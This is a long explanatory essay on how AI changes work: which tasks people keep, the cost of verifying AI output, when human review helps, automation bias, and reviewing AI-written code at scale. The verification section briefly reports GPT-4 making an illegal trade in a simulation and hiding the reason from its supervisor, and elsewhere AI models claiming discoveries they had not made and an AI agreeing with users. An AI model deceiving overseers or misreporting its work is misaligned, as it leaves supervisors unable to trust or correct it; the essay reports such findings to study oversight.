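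All of this assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, which is a generous assumption. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend longer on strategy, but four hours of thought about a case may be only slightly better than two. Suppose doubling her time improves each of her two remaining tasks by 10% rather than 100%. Giving the other two to an AI of quality 0.8 then reduces output from 1 to 0.77, so she would do better to keep all four.

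Even when workers become more productive, there may be fewer jobs like theirs. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. Nine of them lose their jobs if customers buy no more calculators than before, but the firm hires if lower prices attract enough new customers. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, applies the same reasoning to a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people whose jobs are 90% automated will do the other 10%. Some will, but in other occupations the job will shrink and fewer people will do it.

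In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, the economist Luis Garicano reports that employment among American travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com peak. But average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Online booking replaced the agents' ticketing work, and those who stayed sell planning and personal itineraries. Some of the rise in earnings may have occurred only because the worst-paid agents left. Still, the pattern fits the prediction in *The Remainder Effect* (Bessen, Denk and Meng, 2022) that automation raises the reward for skill in the remaining tasks.

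People in jobs with few tasks get little of this protection. Imas points out that a firm will be keener to spend $10 million on automating a task if it is the last one left, because the firm then saves the whole wage. He therefore worries more about long-haul lorry drivers than about management consultants. A reader commented on his essay that the consultants' value may keep rising until AI can do their last task and then collapse almost overnight. In the table, the collapse happens when the AI's quality passes 4.

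A person may also keep a task because doing it makes her better at another one. In *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, workers keep doing some tasks that a machine could do because the practice helps them with tasks the machine can't do. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient. At the charity, the manager might drive one route a week, even if a volunteer or a self-driving car would be quicker, because that is how she finds out which street floods.

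### Routine work and exceptions

In many offices, some people do the routine work and pass whatever they can't solve to somebody who knows more. Ide and Talamàs add AI to a standard model of this arrangement. Each person has a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1, and each piece of work contains a problem whose difficulty is equally likely to be anywhere on the same scale. A person with knowledge 0.5 can solve half the problems. A "worker" passes the problems they can't solve to a "solver", who spends a fraction *h* of her time on each request whether or not she knows the answer, so one solver can support 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) workers with knowledge *z*.

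If *h* is 0.5, a solver with knowledge 0.9 can support four workers with knowledge 0.5. Together they solve 3.6 problems, compared with 2.9 if all five worked separately. They solve more together because the workers handle the easy problems, which leaves the solver more time for the hard ones.

In the model, AI turns computing power into any number of identical workers or solvers. The effects depend on whether it has as much knowledge as the people who were workers before AI or as much as those who were solvers.

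A "basic" AI, which has a worker's knowledge, takes over routine work and moves some people up to become solvers, who handle exceptions. The best solvers switch to supporting AI, so the people left in routine work have to turn to less knowledgeable colleagues for help and become less productive. An "advanced" AI, which has a solver's knowledge, instead moves the weakest of the former solvers down into routine work, and people who know little take their hard problems to the AI.

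In the model, who gains from AI depends on how much the AI knows. If *h* is 0.5 and knowledge is spread evenly, the line between workers and solvers before AI is at about 0.76, so an AI with knowledge of 0.85 counts as advanced. When it arrives, the least knowledgeable person's pay rises from 0.36 to 0.43 (in units of one solved problem) and the most knowledgeable person's rises from 1.58 to 2.00, but the pay of someone who knows exactly as much as the AI falls from 1.00 to 0.85. With a much weaker AI, at 0.425, only people near the top gain.

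In the advanced case, people keep routine work that AI would do better, but only because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and computing can do together. Comparative advantage depended on the same condition.

People also keep routine work when AI can only advise, either because it isn't able to act alone or because the law forbids it to. Ide and Talamàs find that this helps the least knowledgeable people most, since AI answers their questions without competing for their jobs. But total output is lower because some computing power goes unused. A government that limits what AI may do alone therefore gives up some output for more equal pay.

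Both orders already exist. Schneier and Sanders's customer-service department, where people take the unusual cases, follows the order of the basic case. The charity, where the AI coordinator plans and people drive, is closer to the advanced case. The same system can be basic in one place and advanced in another, depending on what the people there know. Ide and Talamàs make this point about rich and developing economies, and it presumably also applies to a specialist law firm and a small charity.

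The labour-market evidence is suggestive but old. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, American firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs and more executive ones, which is what a basic AI would cause. Today's systems have far more knowledge, so the case of an advanced AI may now be the better guide.

The model has one scale of knowledge, so whoever can solve a hard problem can also solve every easier one. AI's actual abilities are much less regular, as the Remote Labor Index results showed. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for this by scoring people and AI separately on two kinds of knowledge, with each ahead on one. Together they can solve some problems that neither could solve alone, so people still have a role even if AI knows more overall.

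A more serious difficulty is that workers in the model always know when they have failed. Exceptions can be passed upwards only if somebody recognises them. The AI models that Owen and Bye tested wrote up two discoveries they had not made, so they would not have asked a solver for help.

### The cost of checking

When AI doesn't flag its own failures, somebody has to look for them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this cost, rather than any shortage of intelligence, will limit how much useful work AI does. Verification cost is what it takes, in skilled human time above all, to establish that a piece of work is right. They set it against the cost of automating the work, and give a formula for each:

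cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result is known ÷ expert's experience

The first cost falls quickly because computing power and recorded knowledge keep growing. The second depends on human time. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, when the code fails to run, but an investor in start-ups may wait years to learn whether a choice was good. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost even if the checking itself takes an hour, because somebody bears the risk of an undiscovered mistake throughout. Experience helps because experts can often foresee the outcome, but experts are expensive. Verification by an expert with twice a colleague's experience and three times the wage costs 50% more than verification by the colleague.

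A task is worth automating if the AI costs less than a person's wage, and worth verifying if the check costs less than the organisation will pay for it. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four zones. The jobs below are examples that seem to fit these zones in late 2026, but a better model or a better test could move any of them.

| Zone | Automating | Checking | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
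| Safe Industrial | Cheap | Affordable | Repairing a program that has thorough tests |
| Runaway Risk | Cheap | Too expensive | Writing advice on which start-ups to fund |
| Human Artisan | Hard | Affordable | Transcribing music from a recording |
| Pure Tacit | Hard | Too expensive | Choosing what a laboratory should study for ten years |

The Runaway Risk Zone matters most here, because AI may do the work better than people but checking whether it does is too expensive. Suppose a person charges $100 for an analysis, while an AI does it for $1 but an expert needs $150 worth of time to check the result. A careful organisation would pay the person, but a less careful one would use the AI and skip the check. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to skip it, because the firm keeps the saving while others bear part of the harm if the analysis is wrong. A high verification cost can therefore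 be a good reason to keep people in a job, but firms may replace them anyway.

The careful organisation's choice also assumes that the person's analysis needs no checking. If it needs $60 of checking, the person costs $160 and the AI $151. Catalini and colleagues make the same assumption in their model, which counts an hour of human work in full but counts AI's work only as far as people can verify it. But people also make undetected mistakes, and a bad start-up investment takes just as long to discover whether a person or an AI recommended it. The argument favours people only where their mistakes are easier to find or less damaging than AI's, or where they have more to lose by making them. This may often be true of an accountant with a licence and a twenty-year record, but the model assumes it.

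The two formulas are assumptions too. Catalini and colleagues chose their shape because it is plausible and did not estimate it from data. Nobody has measured a task's "complexity" in their sense. They forecast a widening gap between what AI can do and what people can verify, largely because they assume that computing grows while human attention doesn't. The measurements they cite come from other people's studies and support separate steps in the argument. In one 2023 study, GPT-4 played a stock trader in a simulation, made an illegal trade and hid the reason from its supervisor. This shows that an AI can conceal something a supervisor would want to know, but not how much time or money finding out would take. GPT-4 is also long out of date.

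The obvious objection is that checking may become easy as well. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. Working out a rota for fourteen volunteers is hard, but a simple program can confirm that nobody has two shifts at once. Catalini and colleagues accept part of this objection. In their model, once somebody turns a check into a test that a machine can run, it no longer counts as verification and becomes another task to automate. They also want better tools for seeing what an AI has done, and simulated practice for human experts, whose numbers may fall if AI takes the junior work that people learn from.

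They are more doubtful about using AI to check AI, because the two may share blind spots, as Liu also warns. The Remote Labor Index's AI judge was too lenient, which supports their doubt, though that is one judge on one kind of work. Checking will probably become easy first for work such as rotas, where a correct answer has a definite form, and stay hard where the only real test is what happens years later.

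### When people want a person

Even if AI's work were better, cheap and easy to check, some people would still want a person to do it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person judged nine of 45 tasks that an AI agent might do for them, one from each of nine areas of life. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than physical health, mental health and professional work. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation of it. Worries about privacy made no separate difference once the researchers had allowed for other factors.

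In their own words, many respondents said that AI could do much of a task as long as they stayed involved or had the final say. Workers expressed similar preferences in WORKBank, the survey that JobBench draws on, which covered 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Wheeler and colleagues report that these workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI, and that for nearly half of the tasks they wanted more human control than experts thought necessary.

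These are stated preferences, and a person who says she would rather have a human travel agent may still book with the AI when she sees the price. Evidence about what people pay is rarer. Garicano cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel on how much extra people pay to own something others can't have. This premium fell by half when a machine had made the object. The finding suggests that people in some markets will pay more for human work, though it probably applies more to paintings than to invoices.

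Preferences may also change with use. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated. Using AI may have changed their minds, or people who like automation may try it sooner. In some earlier experiments, people abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than a person. In others, they gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's.

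People may also keep the job of making decisions that others have to live with. Garicano describes a building site where the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day and the contract doesn't settle who goes first, so somebody has to decide. He argues that people accept a decision they dislike if the process looks fair and the person who decided will answer for it, whereas nobody can sue an AI or fire it in any way that matters to it. An AI coordinator could probably divide the Christmas shifts among the fourteen volunteers more evenly than the manager, but the volunteer who gets Christmas Day may accept it more readily from the manager, especially if the manager is working on Boxing Day herself. Garicano concedes that AI could in principle acquire the standing to make such decisions, but the courts, licences and registers that support human managers took centuries to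 build.

An organisation may also do better to leave a decision with a person, even if an AI predicts more accurately, because people who expect the AI to decide may stop making the effort to find things out. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Susan Athey and others that shows this in theory. This is Aghion and Tirole's argument about initiative, applied to people who work alongside an AI. It is strongest when those people know things the AI can't learn any other way. If sensors report every flooded street, the charity loses much less when its volunteers stop reporting them.

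## When does adding a person improve an AI's result?

An organisation that keeps its people still has to decide whether they should work on the same tasks as the AI. The usual proposal is that the AI does the work and a person checks it, as the charity's manager does on Sunday evenings. Her check can also make the plan worse, because she is free to replace a good route with a worse one.

Whether the manager helps depends on what the combined result is compared with. Augmentation means that a person with an AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means that the two together do better than either alone. If the manager alone would get 60% of the routes right, the AI alone 90% and the two together 80%, they achieve augmentation but not synergy. The charity would then get better routes by sending out the AI's plan without the manager's review.

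### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments tried several set-ups or measured several outcomes, which gave 370 effect sizes in all.

An effect size puts different experiments on one scale by dividing the difference between two average scores by the typical spread of the scores (the standard deviation). On this scale, people with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On a test where scores typically vary by ten points around the average, giving people an AI would raise their score by 6.4 points, and leaving the whole job to whichever was better alone would add another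 2.3.

The average combines opposite results, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that other researchers had set up in the same way. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, which matters because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems.

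The kind of task mattered too. When people had to choose from a fixed set of options, a person and an AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, they did 0.19 better. There were only 34 effect sizes for creative tasks, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

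Results varied so much between experiments that the average poorly predicts what will happen in any particular office. Beating the better of the person and the AI is also a demanding standard, because an organisation can only leave a job to the better one if it already knows which that is. The review left out work that neither could do alone, where combining them might help most.

Most of the AI in those experiments predates ChatGPT or works quite differently from it. In October 2026 the same three researchers released an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and checked small samples of the agents' work themselves. Across 420 papers, people with generative AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone. Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in these the combination scored 0.35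 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Hardly any of the studies were in the earlier set, so this is close to an independent confirmation.

The update accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it probably contains little on models released in 2026. Those models are unlikely to reverse the result, because a stronger AI will more often be better than the person, and combinations did badly in such cases in the 2024 review.

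### When review raises accuracy

Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this pattern. Let *a* be the probability that the AI is right. A reviewer wrongly overturns a right answer with probability *f*. She catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, and once she has caught it, she replaces it with the right one with probability *c*. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left it alone, or if the AI was wrong and she both caught the error and repaired it. Therefore

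final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*dc*.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 90% of them right. A reviewer catches half of the 100 errors and repairs 80% of those, or 40. If she also overturns 5% of the 900 right answers, she adds 45 errors, and accuracy falls to 89.5% even though the organisation has paid for her time. If she overturns only 2%, she adds 18 errors and accuracy rises to 92.2%.

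Review improves accuracy only if *f* is less than (1 − *a*)*dc*/*a*. For the same reviewer, this limit falls quickly as the AI gets better.

| AI's accuracy alone | Most that review could add (if *f* = 0) | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 points | 27% |
| 80% | 8 points | 10% |
| 90% | 4 points | 4.4% |
| 95% | 2 points | 2.1% |
| 99% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

A reviewer who wrongly overturns one right answer in twenty would raise the 60% system's accuracy to 73% but lower the 99% system's to about 94%, even though she is equally skilled in both cases.

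In practice, her skill would probably change too. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists reduced vigilance after seeing many accurate outputs as one way review fails, and this lowers *d*. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi found something similar in seven clinical case studies in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). In what they call the dominance trap, people correct the AI less when it is much stronger, so the combination loses the benefit of corrections they could have made. They also found that synergy can survive some undue deference to the AI, as long as people and the AI tend to make mistakes on different cases.

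It can be hard to tell which of these quantities is changing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have become less likely to overrule correct findings (a fall in *f*) or less likely to catch false ones (a fall in *d*). Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but it is a crude measure of diagnostic accuracy.

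The formula counts every error equally, which can make review look worse than it is. With the 99% system and *f* at 5%, the reviewer spoils about 50 answers in 1,000 and repairs 4. Her review is still worthwhile if each error she repairs would have done more than about twelve times as much harm as each one she introduces. At the charity, most of the manager's bad corrections would add a few minutes to somebody's drive, whereas one good correction might keep peanuts away from a person with an allergy. She doesn't even need to find the right replacement, because withholding the meal prevents the worst of the harm. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, where rare errors can be extremely harmful.

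This suggests that the manager should spend her time where errors would do the most harm, and change a route only if she has information the AI lacks. That gets harder when an AI produces more work than anyone can read, which the next section covers.

### Freestyle chess

Chess went through that whole table in a few decades. In freestyle chess, players may consult computers, databases and one another during the game. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an open freestyle tournament with three ordinary computers, although some of their opponents were grandmasters who also had computers. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, credited their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions, which he said made up for their weaker chess.

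For some years, human-computer chess teams were a favourite example of how people and AI would work together, and at the time the teams were ahead. Then chess programs improved so much that a person who overrode the program's move was usually making a mistake. People could still prepare openings or choose between programs, but they had less and less to add during play.

The history of freestyle chess shows that evidence of synergy can go out of date. Somebody who set up a human-computer partnership because of the 2005 result would have needed to check every few years whether the human was still helping. But chess suits computers unusually well, since everything relevant is on the board and every game has a clear result, so its history doesn't show that people will stop being useful in every kind of joint work.

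### Automation bias and undue distrust

A reviewer can go wrong by trusting the AI too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking, lets errors through. Undue distrust makes people throw away good answers. These problems need opposite remedies, so training staff to be more sceptical of AI may make things worse if they already trust it too little.

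In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) measured both tendencies in 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients. With each X-ray, they saw an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. Agarwal and colleagues scored the answers against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test.

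The AI read the images more accurately than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards the AI's. The advice helped when the AI's predictions were confident but did harm when they were uncertain. The radiologists also had useful information that the AI lacked, since seeing the patient's clinical history made them more accurate.

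Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two errors. To find them, they compare each radiologist's estimate with the one that an ideal reasoner would have reached from the same evidence. In simplified form, their model is

strength of final belief = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (the person's own evidence),

where evidence is measured in the logarithm of the odds, and this *d* is a weight unrelated to the *d* in the review formula. An ideal reasoner sets both weights to 1. Someone with automation bias gives the AI too much weight compared with her own evidence, so *b* is greater than *d*. Someone who distrusts it has *b* less than *d*, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists, on the whole, showed neglect.

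They also wrongly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Suppose half of a group of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI's estimate is also 80%. If the two used unrelated evidence, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI is reacting to the same shadow, its estimate adds almost no new information, and she should stay near 80%.

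In the model, a radiologist who counts the same shadow twice, once in her own reading and once through the AI's estimate, can do worse than if she had never seen that estimate. If she only gives the AI too little weight, she still does better with it than without it, because she uses some of its information. The usual advice to "trust the AI more" would not fix the double counting and might make it worse.

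The AI in this experiment was an image classifier from 2019, so the result is better evidence about how people use advice than about what AI can now do in radiology. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a more general experiment on how people change their beliefs after advice from an AI, also found automation neglect. But neglect is not universal. Among the radiologists whom Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed, some rejected half of the AI's positive findings and others accepted nearly all of them, so they can't all have been giving the AI the right weight.

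In the 2024 review, explanations made no significant difference, even though a reviewer who knows why the AI chose an answer should be better able to judge it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers and found a possible reason. Explanations were associated with synergy when participants learned afterwards whether they had been right, and with losses when they never found out. The pattern is tentative because the studies differed in other ways too, but it makes sense, since a persuasive explanation is only useful to someone who has had the chance to learn which ones turn out to be wrong. The charity's manager gets some such feedback when a driver tells her on Tuesday that the route she changed took an hour longer.

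### Sending whole cases to one or the other

If people are bad at combining their own judgement with an AI's, an organisation can have one or the other decide each case instead. Agarwal and colleagues worked out which patients should go to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate, allowing for the cost of the radiologist's time. Most patients were best left to the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Radiologists took about as long with the AI's estimate as without it. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more patients would have gone to a radiologist with AI.

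Dividing cases between a person and an AI works when the AI's confidence gives some indication of which cases it will get wrong. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall, but 97% of the time on the four-fifths of cases where it is confident and only 62% of the time on the rest. If a person who is right 80% of the time on those unsure cases takes them over, accuracy rises to 0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 80%, or 93.6%. The result improves even though she is less accurate than the AI overall, because she never sees the confident answers and so can't change correct ones to wrong ones.

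If the AI were right 90% of the time whether it sounded confident or not, handing a fifth of the cases to the same person would lower accuracy to 88%. An AI that was right 92% of the time on its own, but whose confidence was equally uninformative, would still be a worse partner than the 90% AI whose confidence showed which cases to pass on.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, prove a general version of this result. Metacognitive sensitivity is how reliably a person or an AI is more confident when right than when wrong. They tested the theory on 4,800 distorted photographs labelled by both people and image classifiers, using a rule that followed whichever was likelier to be right on each photograph. The predicted accuracy closely matched the actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.92, and a less accurate AI was sometimes the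 better partner. Because a formula made the choice, the experiment shows what is possible when the cases are divided well, not that a busy manager would divide them well by instinct.

The cases that confuse the AI may also confuse people, and then the 80% assumed for the person is too high. An AI that doesn't detect its own failures, like Owen and Bye's models, also won't pass those cases to a person. An organisation therefore needs to check the AI's confidence against its results before using that confidence to assign cases. In some fields the law requires human oversight whether or not it improves the result.

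Dividing a job between people and AI is another way to avoid joint decisions. In the 2026 update, people and AI did better together when they handled different parts. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, and in their 2024 review just three experiments had assigned the parts in advance. But the finding fits the arithmetic, since a person who only checks allergies can't make a good route worse.

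### Open-ended work

The review formula applies less well to designing a product, because there is no single right answer to overturn. The best-known field experiment on such work, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026), took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In it, 791 of the company's professionals spent a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI built on GPT-4 (GPT-4o for the July participants). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know who had used AI then rated the proposals.

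Compared with individuals working without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI therefore did at least as well as two people without it. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

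Adding a second person when the first already had AI barely changed the average quality of proposals, but it may have produced more outstanding ones. About 6% of individuals without AI had a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 15% of pairs with AI. Individuals with AI were not clearly more likely to reach the top tenth than those without. A company that will develop only its few best ideas might reasonably pay for the second person, though the difference between pairs with AI and individuals with AI could be due to chance.

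All of these gains are augmentation. The experiment cannot show synergy because it had no group in which the AI worked alone. Many participants kept more than three-quarters of the AI's sentences in their final proposals. They may have steered it carefully towards those sentences, or the AI might have written something nearly as good from the brief alone. A newer model than GPT-4 would presumably do better both with people and without them.

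One result hints that people contributed by choosing well between ideas. Everybody produced five ideas and then picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI's tendency to agree with people may have dulled their judgement, or that people know their own ideas better than ones they developed with a machine. The AI's ideas were good enough to outweigh the poorer choices. An organisation might get both benefits by letting people use AI to produce ideas and then having a pair of colleagues choose between them without it, but the experiment did not test this.

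MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports Vaccaro's finding that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The charity could do this fairly easily with its twenty old Sunday plans, by comparing the manager's routes, the AI coordinator's routes and the AI coordinator's routes after the manager's corrections. It would need to repeat the test with each new model, because a manager who improves the plans of an AI that is right 90% of the time may make a more accurate model's plans worse.

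## Can people find the faults in work that AI produces in bulk?

The charity's manager reads one plan a week. If the charity grew to cover forty towns, she would have forty plans every Sunday evening and no more time to read them. She could glance at each plan and approve it, or look for faults in a few.

In adversarial review, the reviewer's job is to find faults in the work rather than to approve it. She benefits from finding a fault, whereas an approver benefits mostly from getting the work out on time. She sees the evidence as well as the conclusion, so for a meal plan she would read the clients' allergy forms alongside the menu. She also had no part in making the work, so she has no reason to defend it. The manager's Sunday-evening check is closer to approval.

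The best evidence on reviewing in bulk comes from software, because programmers' tools record every change and who looked at it. A developer proposes a change to a program in a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges the change into the program.

### When output outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold,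 so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. Of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were about 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those had no human review, nine times as many. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before (about 65 of the 310, up from 39 of the 100), but the number of pull requests grew faster.

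These measures showed no collapse in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature.

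A flat revert rate is good evidence that the AI's changes did not regularly break the product, because somebody would have had to undo them. It is much weaker evidence about faults that nobody has noticed, and a security hole can go undiscovered for years. The rate also misses any fault that a developer repairs without undoing the whole change. Developers may notice fewer faults when fewer of them read the code. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The merge rate is even less informative, because a more lenient reviewer would raise it.

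Other organisations show a similar decline in review, though less uniformly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with a trace. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. In open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer to change, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by a person with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from people with little stake in the code passed faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though a project trying to find faults would presumably scrutinise them more.

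The same bottleneck appears in software releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. With all the available AI tools, developers recorded 180% more changes to code but published only 30% more releases, or finished versions for people to use. With AI agents that work alongside the developer, lines of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

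Demirer and colleagues explain this by how poorly extra AI output substitutes for human effort at the next stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. For a single stage in which both count equally, the standard formula is then

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the code that arrives, *H* is the human effort available to deal with it, and both start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and no amount of further code adds more than a fraction of a point to that.

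Review is only part of this bottleneck, since releases also wait for testing and for decisions about what customers want. A release may also contain more than it used to. But the result does suggest that a firm should move people from writing towards the later stages, which is one of the options that Demirer proposes in an interview with Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

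### What AI critics catch

An organisation that can't find enough reviewers can have an AI read everything and point people to likely faults. OpenAI tried this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that criticised code written by ChatGPT. AI critics have improved so much since then that even results from early 2026 are out of date.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs. Each change contained a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The reviewers could explore the whole program, but nobody told them there was a bug to find. Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its top five findings in 71.9% of cases, for about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, did so in 47.7%.

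Human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs and missed the other half, which came to light later. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. The second result is a strong argument for using an AI critic. Yang and colleagues also report that people alone catch 50% of the bugs, and people together with Opus 5 catch 82.1%. These two figures are weak evidence of human skill, because the 50% is the proportion of the test that came from human reviewers' comments. The 82.1% is that half plus 64.2% of the rest.

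The critics did worse when the fault depended on something outside the change. On 800 further changes from two large private collections of code, where such faults were more common, performance fell by up to 25.5%. The difficulty was mostly in diagnosis. Averaged over six leading models, the AI reviewers opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it relied on a code comment and the author's description of what the condition was supposed to do, without checking what it did.

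False alarms are harder to measure. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them matched the known bug. The others may have been real faults, matters of taste or mistakes. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) measured both the catch rate and the share of comments worth reading, though with older models. GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5-mini each caught about a third of the known faults, but the share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower for GPT-5-mini. AI judges rated 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, yet it caught only 8.1% of the known faults, so a company that asked its developers whether they liked the comments would have badly overestimated it. *CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that AI reviewers designed to find every hidden problem tended to produce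 many false alarms.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI-written changes contain a serious fault, and a critic flags 72 of these along with 90 sound changes. People then have 162 changes to examine instead of 1,000, and almost half of them are faulty. If the critic flags 450 sound changes, people have 522 to examine and only one in seven is faulty, so they may well stop taking the flags seriously. In both cases, all 28 faulty changes that the critic missed go through unless somebody also checks a sample of what it passed.

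Even accurate comments can draw reviewers' attention to the wrong things. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. One remedy might be for people to look for serious faults before they read the AI's review.

### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

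If one AI reviewer misses 20% of faults, adding another seems an easy improvement. Two reviewers whose misses are unrelated would both miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. But if some faults are hard for both, they will overlook many of the same ones. When each reviewer misses a share *m* of the faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

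A correlation of 0 means that the second reviewer is no more likely to miss a fault because the first missed it, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults (*m* = 0.2) and the correlation is 0.5 (*r* = 0.5), both miss 12%. The second reviewer still catches some of the faults the first missed, but only half as many as if their misses were unrelated.

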